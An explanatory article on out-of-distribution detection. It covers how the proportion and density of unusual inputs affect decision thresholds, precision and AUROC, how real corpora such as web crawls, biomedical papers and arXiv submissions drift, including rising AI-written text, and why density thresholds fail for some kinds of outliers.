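# Can the proportion and density of out-of-distribution data be assumed for real deployment corpora?

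## What are the proportion and density of out-of-distribution data, and why do detectors depend on them?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the data the system was trained on. A classifier that sorts documents into sixteen types will assign a document of a seventeenth type to one of those sixteen, sometimes with high confidence. A detector flags such inputs so that a person or another system can deal with them. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trace the need for detection to the closed-world assumption that training data and the data met in use come from the same distribution. Deployed language systems often violate this assumption. For example, developers build a dialogue system to handle a finite list of requests, but users also make requests that are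 not on the list.

How well a detector works depends on the proportion of out-of-distribution (OOD) data among the inputs it will receive, and on the density of that data, meaning how it is spread over all the inputs that could occur. Developers don't know the proportion or the density before deployment.

### A document classifier meets new documents

The standard benchmark for document classification, RVL-CDIP, holds 400,000 page images in sixteen categories such as invoice, letter, memo and resume. The pages come from litigation against American tobacco companies, and none is more recent than 2006. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested how classifiers trained on it perform on two other sets of documents. The first has 2,915 pages that belong to none of the sixteen categories, including court filings, sheet music, timelines and schedules. The second has 1,002 pages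 that do belong to the categories but come from public-records archives and web searches, most of them created digitally and after 2006. An office that installed such a classifier today would receive both kinds of page, and the classifier should accept an invoice from 2024 but reject sheet music.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution on which the builders trained and calibrated the system, written p_in. OOD data come from any other source that the detector ought to flag, and their distribution is p_out. The 2024 invoice also differs from the training pages, but the detector ought not to flag it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs look different but the rule that links an input to its label still holds. Sheet music is a case of semantic shift, since no correct label exists for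 it. Covariate shift in ID data over time is called drift, and a good detector tolerates it.

The detector gives each input x a score s(x), higher for more unusual inputs, and flags x when the score passes a threshold. A simple score is one minus the classifier's confidence, which is usually the largest of the probabilities produced by its last step, the softmax. Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, applied a rule of this kind to an earlier version of the same test pages. They found that the confidence scores of in-scope and out-of-scope pages overlapped heavily. When scores overlap, any threshold will misclassify some pages, and raising it to wrongly flag fewer in-scope pages means missing more out-of-scope ones.

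Two rates describe those mistakes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR), or power, is the share of OOD inputs that it correctly flags. The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states that this area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting one half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Many papers treat ID as the positive class, which swaps the meaning of the two rates, so a reader has to check the convention before comparing figures.

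When Larson and Leach compared the out-of-scope pages with the old tobacco test pages, thirteen models reached AUROCs between 0.808 and 0.960. When they used contemporary in-scope pages instead, the AUROCs of five convolutional networks, which use only the page image, fell to between 0.594 and 0.673. The scores of models that use the text barely changed. Larson and Leach think the image models had learned the look of old scans, and so scored clean modern pages as unusual whatever their content. At the threshold that accepts 95% of contemporary in-scope pages (an FPR of 5%), even the best of the thirteen models caught only 40.5% of the out-of-scope pages.

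### Proportion, and three things called density

Write π for the proportion, the share of deployment data that is OOD. If each arriving document is an independent draw, the distribution the system meets in use is a mixture:

p_deploy(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula, except that π stands for the ID share. The builders have samples from p_in but don't know π or p_out, and p_out combines several properties that cause different problems.

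The shape of the OOD distribution describes where OOD data lie among all possible inputs, such as whether they are court filings or sheet music, and in what mix. Its overlap with p_in is how often OOD data fall where ID data also fall. This overlap limits how well any detector can perform, because two documents that look the same to the system get the same score wherever they came from.

OOD data may also form tight groups in input space or lie scattered as one-off oddities. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that news articles which at first fit no cluster later join coherent topics or help to form them, so scattered outliers may be the early members of a group. Clustering affects how far we can trust an average. A TPR of 60% over many scattered oddities means that the detector catches roughly six in ten on any given day. If the OOD data are one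 tight group of near-identical forms, the detector will tend to catch almost all of them or almost none.

OOD data can also cluster in time. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) tests its monitor for image and audio models on very small devices, using streams that place short bursts of OOD inputs between stretches of ID data. The mixture formula cannot represent these bursts because it treats arrivals as independent. Suppose an archive takes in 1,000 documents a day for 100 days, and 1% of the total, or 1,000 documents, are OOD. If 500 of them arrive on each of two days, π is 50% on those days and zero on the other 98, so no single day has the overall proportion of 1%.

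### The best decision rule

Suppose a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed OOD input costs c_FN. For a document x, the ID part of the traffic contributes density (1 − π) p_in(x) and the OOD part contributes π p_out(x). Flagging x is a mistake when the document is ID, so it carries an expected cost proportional to c_FP (1 − π) p_in(x). Letting x pass is a mistake when the document is OOD, at a cost proportional to c_FN π p_out(x). The cheaper action is to flag x when the second quantity is larger, and rearranging gives:

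flag x when p_out(x) / p_in(x) > (1 − π) c_FP / (π c_FN)

This rule chooses the action with the lower expected cost at every x, so no other rule has a lower expected cost overall. The likelihood ratio on the left compares how typical the document is of OOD data with how typical it is of ID data. p_out appears only in this ratio, which ranks documents by how suspicious they look. The proportion appears only on the right, together with the costs, and determines how far down the ranking documents should be flagged.

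In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett derive the right-hand side geometrically as the slope of the lines of equal expected cost on a plot of TPR against FPR. In their example, ordinary cases outnumber interesting ones by five to one, so the slope is 5 when the two kinds of error cost the same. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 0.2, and the best operating point raises far more alarms. With equal costs, the likelihood-ratio cutoff is 1 when π is 50%, 99 when π is 1% and 999 when π is 0.1%.

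Some formulations include π only indirectly, through the costs of errors. Paplhám and colleagues derive a cutoff of c₁/c₂ for the same ratio, where c₁ and c₂ are costs applied to the two error rates and not to individual errors. Anyone setting these costs for a real archive must therefore multiply the cost of a single false alarm by 1 − π and the cost of a single miss by π.

A more substantial way to avoid needing the OOD proportion π is to fix the FPR at a tolerable level, such as 5%, and maximize the TPR at that level, instead of weighing the two kinds of error against each other. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, shows that thresholding the likelihood ratio is again the best rule, with the cutoff now set by the FPR alone. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use the lemma to argue that the ratio is the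 principled score, not just a fix for scores that fail. The rule no longer depends on π, but it still depends on the OOD density p_out, which is the numerator of the ratio.

A detector that drops the numerator as well, and flags whatever is rare under p_in, can fail. Zhang and Wischik show this with a small example in which ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow a narrower one with the same mean. The OOD points sit where ID data are densest, so on average they have a higher density under p_in than the ID points do. Among documents, an equivalent might be a large volume of boilerplate that is more generic than nearly everything in the original collection. The effect also occurs in practice, at least for images. Zhang and Wischik recount an experiment in which a density model trained on one set of small photographs gave higher densities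 to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

If the narrower distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, a detector that flags points far from the centre has an AUROC of about 0.06, much worse than guessing. A detector that uses the likelihood ratio flags points near the centre instead, and catches about 47% of the OOD data at an FPR of 5%. No detector can catch more at that FPR, because the two distributions overlap. The ratio is highest at the centre, where it equals 10. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the detector should flag a point only when the ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, where π is the proportion of OOD data. This cutoff is above 10 whenever π is below one eleventh, or about 9%, so below that proportion the best policy is to flag nothing. Whether the detector is worth using therefore depends on the proportion of OOD data in the traffic.

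Practical detectors rarely have p_out, so they substitute something for it, often implicitly. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on text, points out that most detectors that measure distance from the training data in effect estimate only p_in and treat p_out as uniform, as if strange documents were equally likely to be anything. Other methods use a stand-in, such as a large auxiliary dataset. Any score that ranks inputs implies an assumption about density, even one based on the classifier's uncertainty about the label. Zhang and Wischik show that the entropy of the predicted probabilities corresponds to some p_out, though they know of no work on what that distribution looks like.

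### What an alarm is worth

Someone who has to read the flagged documents will want to know what share of them are really OOD. This share, the precision, follows from the two rates and the proportion:

precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, much better than any of the document models above, runs on 100,000 documents.

| Proportion π | OOD documents | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
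|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | about 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | about 2% |

The detector is the same in each row. When OOD documents are rare, the 5% of ordinary documents it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of OOD documents it correctly flags. For the best document model in Larson and Leach's test, with a TPR of 40.5% at the same FPR, the shares of flagged documents that are OOD would be 89%, 7.6% and 0.8%.

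In the archive with the burst, π is 1% overall and about 16% of alarms are correct, as in the middle row. But 95% of alarms are correct on the two days of the burst, and every alarm is false on the other 98 days. Someone checking the alarms could reasonably learn from the first month to ignore the detector, and would then miss the burst.

A detector with a TPR of 95% needs an FPR just under 1% for half of its alarms to be correct when π is 1%, and just under 0.1% when π is 0.1%. Rates that low are hard to measure. In a test set of about 1,000 in-scope pages, the size of Larson and Leach's, an FPR of 0.1% means that one page is wrongly flagged. Proportions this low are plausible, since Provost and Fawcett describe a ratio of 100 ordinary cases to each interesting one as common in fraud detection, and mention reports of ratios above a million to one elsewhere.

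The proportion can also change which of two detectors is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates their precision at a prevalence of 1%, which it describes as plausible for a general stream of content. About 57% of the alarms from one single detector would be correct, against about 13% for an ensemble of several. The ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high, which outweighs its other merits at this prevalence. The paper sensibly advises practitioners to derive thresholds from their own base rate, but they can only do this if they know that rate.

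### Why the standard measures do not show the problem

The detector in the table has the same AUROC in all three rows. AUROC compares the detector's scores on pairs of inputs, one OOD and one ID, so it does not depend on how common either kind is in the traffic.

The likelihood ratio also ranks documents in the same order whatever the OOD proportion π is. If a document's ratio is 99, the probability that it is OOD is 99% when π is 50%, 50% when π is 1%, and about 9% when π is 0.1%. These probabilities call for quite different treatment of the document, but its rank stays the same because a change in π moves every document's probability in the same direction without reordering them. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states that the likelihood-ratio score is equivalent to the output of an ideal classifier trained to tell ID from OOD data, whatever the ratio in which the two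 were mixed during training.

So a good AUROC is evidence of good ranking, but it does not measure precision. It also depends on density, so changing either p_in or p_out will change it. The convolutional networks' AUROC fell to around 0.6 because the ID pages changed while the OOD pages stayed the same, which altered the overlap between them. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. When π is 1%, almost all the useful thresholds have FPRs below a few per cent, a thin strip at the left edge of the curve.

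The field adopted the measure knowing some of this. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) chose AUROC because it sidesteps the choice of a threshold, and warned in the same passage that it is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. It therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which does respond to the base rate. Unfortunately the base rate it responds to is that of the test set, and test sets get theirs by convention or accident:

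- *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD example to every five ID examples throughout, a π of about 17%.
- *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) defined its task with ID and OOD equally likely, a π of 50%.
- In Larson and Leach's data, π is about 7% when the old test pages serve as ID data and about 74% when the contemporary ones do, simply because there are 40,000 of the former and 1,002 of the latter.

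None of these is an estimate of what a deployed system would meet, and nobody presented them as such.

The usefulness of reporting error rates at a fixed threshold depends on who chose the threshold and what data they had seen. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticize benchmarks for treating each pairing of an ID dataset with an OOD dataset as a separate problem, and often setting a new threshold for each. In deployment, operators must set a single threshold before they know what data the system will receive.

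Their own experiment, on images, used ODIN, a detector that sharpens the softmax score by rescaling the outputs and slightly perturbing the input. The network was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the OOD data were pictures of house numbers. With a threshold tuned to the house numbers, ODIN wrongly flagged 18.5% of ID images and missed 18.5% of OOD ones. With a threshold set on ID data alone, at an FPR of 5%, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers but only 4.3% of a different OOD set, drawn from a wider collection of photographs. Tuning the threshold to each OOD dataset therefore uses information about p_out that will not be available in deployment.

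Confusion over which class is positive makes this harder to notice. Benchmarks often report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, which can refer to two different thresholds. If ID is the positive class, the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, and an operator can set it from ID data before deployment. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and setting it requires a sample of the OOD data, so it is not available in practice.

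### Two responses

An operator therefore needs the density p_out to rank documents well, and the proportion π to choose a cutoff or judge how far to trust an alarm. Narasimhan and colleagues note that p_out is unlikely to be readily available, since the task assumes that out-of-distribution data are wholly unlike the training data. Provost and Fawcett note that proportions are also seldom known precisely and, in the case of fraud, change from month to month.

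One response is to adopt a shift model, an explicit assumption about how deployment data differ from ID data. For example, one might assume that new documents resemble some auxiliary collection, or that the mixture stays stable long enough to estimate π from unlabelled deployment data, which is possible only under further conditions. Narasimhan and colleagues' second method takes a similar approach, learning from an unlabelled "wild" sample that mixes ID and OOD data. A shift model can supply both sides of the decision rule, so both may be wrong if the model is wrong.

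The alternative is to be agnostic and claim only what holds for every π and every p_out. The simplest example is a threshold set on ID data to give an FPR of 5%. It will flag about 5% of ID documents regardless of how many OOD documents arrive or what they look like, provided the ID data have not drifted. The score behind it still detects some kinds of OOD data better than others, and impossibility theorems rule out a score that does well against all of them. The agnostic guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't limit how much OOD data is missed, and the same 5% threshold missed half of the house numbers.

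## How do real corpora change after a system is deployed?

A threshold set on ID data keeps its FPR only while those data stay the same, and in real collections they rarely do. People who doubt that anyone can assume π or p_out usually make the stronger claim that corpora change in ways nobody can model in advance. If so, an estimate made before deployment will drift from the true value at an unknown speed and in an unknown direction.

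Researchers often say that real corpora evolve continually, but don't measure the change. For example, *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim but tests its method for spotting unfamiliar document collections by adding ready-made benchmark datasets one after another. Archives that record what arrived and when give better evidence, and they show that some things have changed slowly and steadily for years while others have changed abruptly.

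### Topics and vocabulary

Language models can measure how fast text drifts from a system's training data. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, and its perplexity is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, so higher perplexity means less familiar text. Studies from around 2021, including one by Lazaridou and colleagues, found that models do worse as the time between training text and test text grows. Most of this early work covered one kind of source at a few points in time. Luu and colleagues (2022) covered science, news, reviews and tweets, but with only four to seven time steps.

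In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) extended the test to the open web. They trained models in date order on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They tested each successive version of a model on text from past, current and future months, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on the whole period. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was, on average, for a three-billion-parameter model trained by the simplest of their methods.

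| Test text | Latest month seen in training | Months after training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | 0% | 19% |
| General web pages | −1% | 16% |
| Stack Overflow answers | 5% | 15% |
| News pages | 0% | 10% |
| NumPy documentation | 7% | 7% |
| Wikipedia pages | 2% | 6% |
| Mathematics answers | 3% | 1% |

A model that had most recently been trained on one month of web pages did about as well on that month as the model trained on all the data. On later months, its perplexity was 16% higher on average, over gaps of one month to eleven years. Documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library first released in 2016, changed fastest. Mathematics hardly changed at all, and crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for predicting it.

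Li and colleagues tried ten training methods at this scale, but none helped much with later web pages, where the excess stayed between 16% and 18%.

A detector that scores pages by perplexity would therefore give ordinary new web pages higher scores than the pages used to set its threshold. It would flag more than the intended 5% of them, though we can't calculate how many more from an average. On a mathematics forum, the same detector might run for years without this problem.

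The date text arrives is also a poor guide to when it was written, because new crawls still contain old pages. When Li and colleagues tested models on facts from a given month's Wikipedia, performance often peaked years after the crawl from that month. A system that receives documents from the web will keep receiving old ones mixed with newly written ones.

### The mix of sources

A corpus can change without any author writing differently if its mix of sources changes. Li and colleagues found that the shares of Common Crawl text from Wikipedia and from news sites both dropped sharply in 2017. Sites this different are unlikely to have shrunk together, so the drop looks more like a change in how the crawler collected pages. A developer who had measured the mix in 2016 would have been wrong about it a year later, and could not have detected the change by reading the articles.

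Other parts of the mix have changed slowly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Over those seven and a half years, the share of pages only in English fell from 39.0% to 35.9%, and the share with 300 words or more rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. Each share changed by less than one percentage point a year on average.

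Even slow changes like these affect a detector whose error rates differ between kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues used detectors of AI-written text, which are weakest on short pages. As pages got longer, the detectors' true positive rate rose, although the detectors themselves had not changed.

The differences in FPR were much larger. The researchers set the threshold of their main detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text in benchmark collections. On web pages from before 2022, when almost all text was human-written, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. At those rates, the FPR would be about 7% for a collection in which a tenth of the pages are bilingual and 16.5% for one in which half are. The false positives also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.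 Such clustering can make an average FPR hard to trust, as it does an average TPR.

### Who or what writes the text

Authorship has changed faster than anything else these studies measured on the web. Whether AI-written text counts as OOD depends on the system. A classifier that sorts papers by subject should tolerate it as drift, but a curator collecting human writing would want to flag it. For that curator, the AI-written share of the corpus is π, the proportion of OOD data.

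Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The growth was very uneven. In August 2026 the share was 29.5% on .com sites but only 5.8% on .gov sites. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, and 11.6% on the best-connected ones. Applying the figure for the whole web to a collection of government documents would overestimate the share by a factor of four.

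The ranking of groups can also change. In January 2025, the AI share of bilingual pages was 3.7 points lower than that of pages with no English. By August 2026, it was 3.2 points higher.

The overall share rose by 21.7 points between December 2021 and August 2026, and the changing mix of websites explains little of that rise. Rising AI use within the two least-connected groups of sites accounts for 15.7 of those points, while growth in the number of pages from those groups accounts for only 1.4. A developer who tracked which sites the pages came from would have missed most of the change.

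A stored collection and a stream of new arrivals can also have different proportions at the same time. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026, after a steep rise. Old pages stay in the crawl, so the AI share of all pages can keep rising towards the share of new ones. This doesn't explain why the share of all pages would rise faster, since a level share of new pages shouldn't have that effect. The two analyses cover different sets of pages, which may explain the remaining difference.

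### How researchers estimate the AI-written share

Nobody can count AI-written pages directly. Every figure of this kind is an inference, and it needs assumptions about what human and AI-written text look like. Suppose a detector flags a share f of all pages. Some of the flags are correct and some are false:

f = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR

Solving for the proportion gives:

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

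The flagged share alone cannot identify π because the two error rates are also unknown. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction that lets the error rates differ between kinds of page and widens the final interval to account for uncertainty in those rates.

They can measure the false positive rate well because they have real web pages from 2019 to 2021. They assume those pages contain almost no AI text, and they checked this with a separate commercial detector, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages.

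The TPR is harder to measure because it requires text that is known to be AI-written and that resembles the AI text now on the web, and such text is scarce. The main detector's TPR ranged from 66% to 100% across the English test collections. If a detector flags 30% of pages and has an FPR of 5%, then π is about 26% with a TPR of 100% and about 41% with a TPR of 66%.

The test data is weaker for other languages. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered, and the AI text in the multilingual collection came from 2023 models. The main detector caught 36.3% of that text, while the commercial one caught 70.8%. The researchers treat 36.3% as the main detector's minimum detection rate on non-English pages. If the true detection rate is higher, they have overestimated the AI share on those pages.

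Some error remains after the correction. For 2019, the corrected estimates range from 0.8% to 4.9% across the groups of sites, although the method assumes almost no AI text that year. An error of a few percentage points is small next to 24%, but it would matter a great deal in measuring a π of 1%.

Another approach counts words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, started from 379 words that became unusually common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) They are words like "potential" and "delves", which can appear in a paper on any subject. Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word. Then q follows the same mixture formula as before:

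q = (1 − π) p_human + π p_LLM

Here p_human is the share of unassisted papers that contain the word, and p_LLM is the share of assisted ones. The researchers fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate p_human for later years. They did not try to measure p_LLM. Since it cannot exceed 1, they could still work out a minimum:

π ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

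In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the line predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by 67 (100 minus 33) shows that authors had used a language model on at least 25% of abstracts. To get closer to the actual proportion, the researchers counted papers containing at least one word from a larger set. If almost every assisted paper contains one, p_LLM is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the actual proportion. They tried sets of different sizes and kept the highest reliable minimum. For full papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, this minimum rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025.

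This method assumes less about AI text than a detector does, but more about human text, because it assumes that human writing continued its pre-2023 trend. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the right proportion to within two points. But the simulation kept human authors' word frequencies constant, so it tested the arithmetic but not the assumption that the trend continued.

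A small error in the line can noticeably change the estimate. To compare countries, the researchers used a fixed set of words, at least one of which appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. Their estimate of 68% for 2025 implies that they expected about 84% of unassisted papers to contain one. If the true share of unassisted papers was 88%, the estimate would fall to about 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be picking up the style of language models, or deliberately avoiding words the models overuse, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger.

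Other studies generate their own examples of AI writing, then find the mixture of human and AI text that makes the text observed in the papers most likely. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) describes this approach. The estimate depends on which model produced the examples and what instructions it received. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 gave estimates of 35% and 18%.

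Estimates for similar literature therefore differ widely. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged only 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022. That figure averages over several years, including months before ChatGPT existed, so it should be lower than an estimate for December 2025. The detector also seems to miss many cases, since it flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed using a language model. However, the sample is tiny, and some of those authors may have used the model only lightly.

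*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that around 10% of papers published in 2024 show signs of AI involvement. Holzwarth and colleagues give a figure about five times as high for full biomedical papers in the same year. Both papers cite surveys that agree with their estimates. In an early 2024 survey, 9% of researchers said they used language models frequently for direct writing tasks, while in a mid-2025 survey, more than 70% said they used them for writing assistance. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI-assisted, since a paper in which a model polished one paragraph would qualify under some definitions but not others.

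The rise is not in doubt, since all these methods find it in every corpus that researchers have followed over time. But even in one of the most closely studied corpora, researchers know the level of π only to within a large factor.

AI assistance has also narrowed the differences between groups of human writers. In 2022, at least one of the fixed set of words appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. A detector that used these words to tell the groups apart would have lost most of its signal by then.

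### Volume and rules at arXiv

arXiv is a server on which researchers post papers, usually before a journal has published them. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of new limits.

Growth in volume does not by itself change π or either density. If every kind of paper had doubled, a detector with an FPR of 5% would have raised about 2,000 false alarms a month instead of 1,000. The share of its alarms that were correct would have stayed the same, but people would have had twice as many alarms to check. arXiv relies on volunteers to check papers, and the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

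The content of submissions also changed. 闻乐 (2026) reports from arXiv's figures that submissions in cs.AI, the artificial-intelligence category, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 while arXiv as a whole roughly doubled, so the category's share of submissions about tripled. (Gault (2026) gives the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, apparently a slip.) A detector trained on the 2024 submissions would now receive a different mix of papers, even if every paper were good.

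arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", of single studies that authors have sliced into several papers, and of dense AI-written ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors send in a large number of the low-quality papers. So unwanted papers tend to arrive in clusters, by author.

arXiv's rules changed several times while this was happening:

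- In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. The technology news site The Decoder notes that such papers were never officially an accepted type, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion.
- In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had been enough before.
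- In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports doubts about whether anyone can police this at scale.
- From October 1, 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month in all categories. A rejected paper still uses up one of the two.

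A new rule can change which documents count as OOD even if the documents stay the same. Suppose a detector flags papers that arXiv doesn't accept. An unreviewed survey of computer-science research might have been accepted in the summer of 2025, but the same text would have been out of scope by the end of the year. The OOD proportion π rises on the day of the change because people are still submitting surveys, then probably falls as they learn the rule.

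Authors also change what they submit in response to rules. A ban for invented references gives them a reason to check their references, which is good for science but removes a sign that a detector could have used. A submission limit that counts rejected papers gives them a reason to hold back weaker work or find a co-author who hasn't reached the limit.

The overall effect of the October limit is still unclear. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that month, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit. We also can't tell from a count of submissions whether the limit changed which papers people sent.

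### What a forecaster could have predicted

Much of this change is arguably manageable. Some trends are slow, and someone who assumed in 2019 that the web's mix of languages would stay roughly constant would have been mostly right. Other changes follow a calendar. Tax officials know when returns will arrive, and newspaper archivists know when the next election is. A model that accounts for seasonal patterns will describe next month's in-distribution data better than one that treats every month alike.

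Some corpora show changes before they reach others. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* points out that authors may have written a new preprint a few weeks before it appears, but a new journal article six to twelve months before. Anyone running a detector on journal articles could look at preprints to anticipate changes.

But a calendar doesn't show what new words an event will introduce. Outsiders may know when the next version of PyTorch is due without knowing what its new functions will be called. Other events aren't scheduled at all. Nobody could have predicted the word "COVID-19" from trends in the medical literature of 2019, since the word did not exist until February 2020.

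The figures above allow a rough test of simple forecasts. Between September 2016 and September 2024, arXiv's monthly submissions grew by an average of 9.6% a year. A forecaster who extended that rate to September 2026 would have predicted about 24,700 submissions for that month, but the actual number was 63% higher.

Extrapolating from the growth rate would have underestimated the AI-written share of the web twice. In February 2023 the share was about 2% and growing by 0.2 points a year. At that rate it would have been about 2.4% in January 2025, but it was about 11%. At the new rate of 4.6 points a year, it would have reached about 18% by August 2026, but it reached 24%.

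For a detector of AI text, the first forecast error, caused by the release of ChatGPT, is far more serious than the second, caused by the later acceleration. If false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, the first forecast would have set the likelihood-ratio cutoff, (1 − π)/π, at about 41 when the right value was about 8, and the detector would have missed a great many documents that it should have flagged. The second forecast would have set the cutoff at about 4.6 instead of 3.2, a modest error.

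These crude forecasts only extend a trend line, and a better forecaster would have done more. After November 2022, a forecaster could have correctly predicted without much difficulty that the AI share would keep rising, and that it would rise more slowly on government sites than on commercial ones. The speed of the rise and the sudden increase among bilingual pages were much harder to predict.

The broad mix of languages and page lengths has been predictable, as have the vocabulary of settled subjects like mathematics and the direction of changes already under way. Sudden breaks have been unpredictable in both their timing and the speed of change that follows, and so have the mix of documents that a crawler or platform will let in and the names of new things.

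Most of the predictable features describe ID data. The unpredictable ones more often concern π and p_out, which a detector's builders already know least about. Forecasts are also more reliable over shorter periods. The AI-written share of the web has recently moved by about 0.7 percentage points a month, so last month's estimate is a good guide to this month's share unless it changes abruptly in between. An estimate made before deployment has to stay accurate for as long as the system is in use.

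## Can one detector work for every kind of out-of-distribution data?

No detector that judges inputs one at a time can detect every kind of OOD data, so a developer who can't forecast π or p_out can't count on one to work whatever they turn out to be. The usual choice is a detector that learns what ID data look like and flags anything rare among them. It needs no examples of OOD data, but it still relies on a particular p_out.

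### The assumption behind a density threshold

If p_out is uniform, the likelihood ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) is largest where p_in(x) is smallest, so the best rule is to flag inputs with low p_in(x). Some other densities for p_out, such as a wider version of p_in, give the same ranking, but most don't.

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed a measure of novelty for neural networks in industrial use and tried it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, credit that paper with interpreting a density threshold as a likelihood ratio in which the out-of-distribution density, p_out, is uniform by default. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, reach the same kind of threshold from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated".

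For example, suppose p_in is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector can flag exactly 5% of it in infinitely many ways. It could flag points more than 1.96 from zero (the density threshold), points above 1.645, or points within 0.063 of zero. The table shows the TPR of each rule for four kinds of OOD data.

| OOD data | Flag far from zero | Flag high values | Flag close to zero |
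|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 80% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 85% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Narrow peak at 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Narrow peak at 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The density threshold does well on the uniform data, with an AUROC of 0.92, and no rule with a 5% FPR could catch more of that data. It catches nothing from the narrow peak at zero, the case that Zhang and Wischik used. Flagging high values is the best possible rule for the second row, and flagging points close to zero is the best for the third. More ID data wouldn't help a developer choose between the three rules, because they all have the same FPR.

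### "Equally likely" depends on the units

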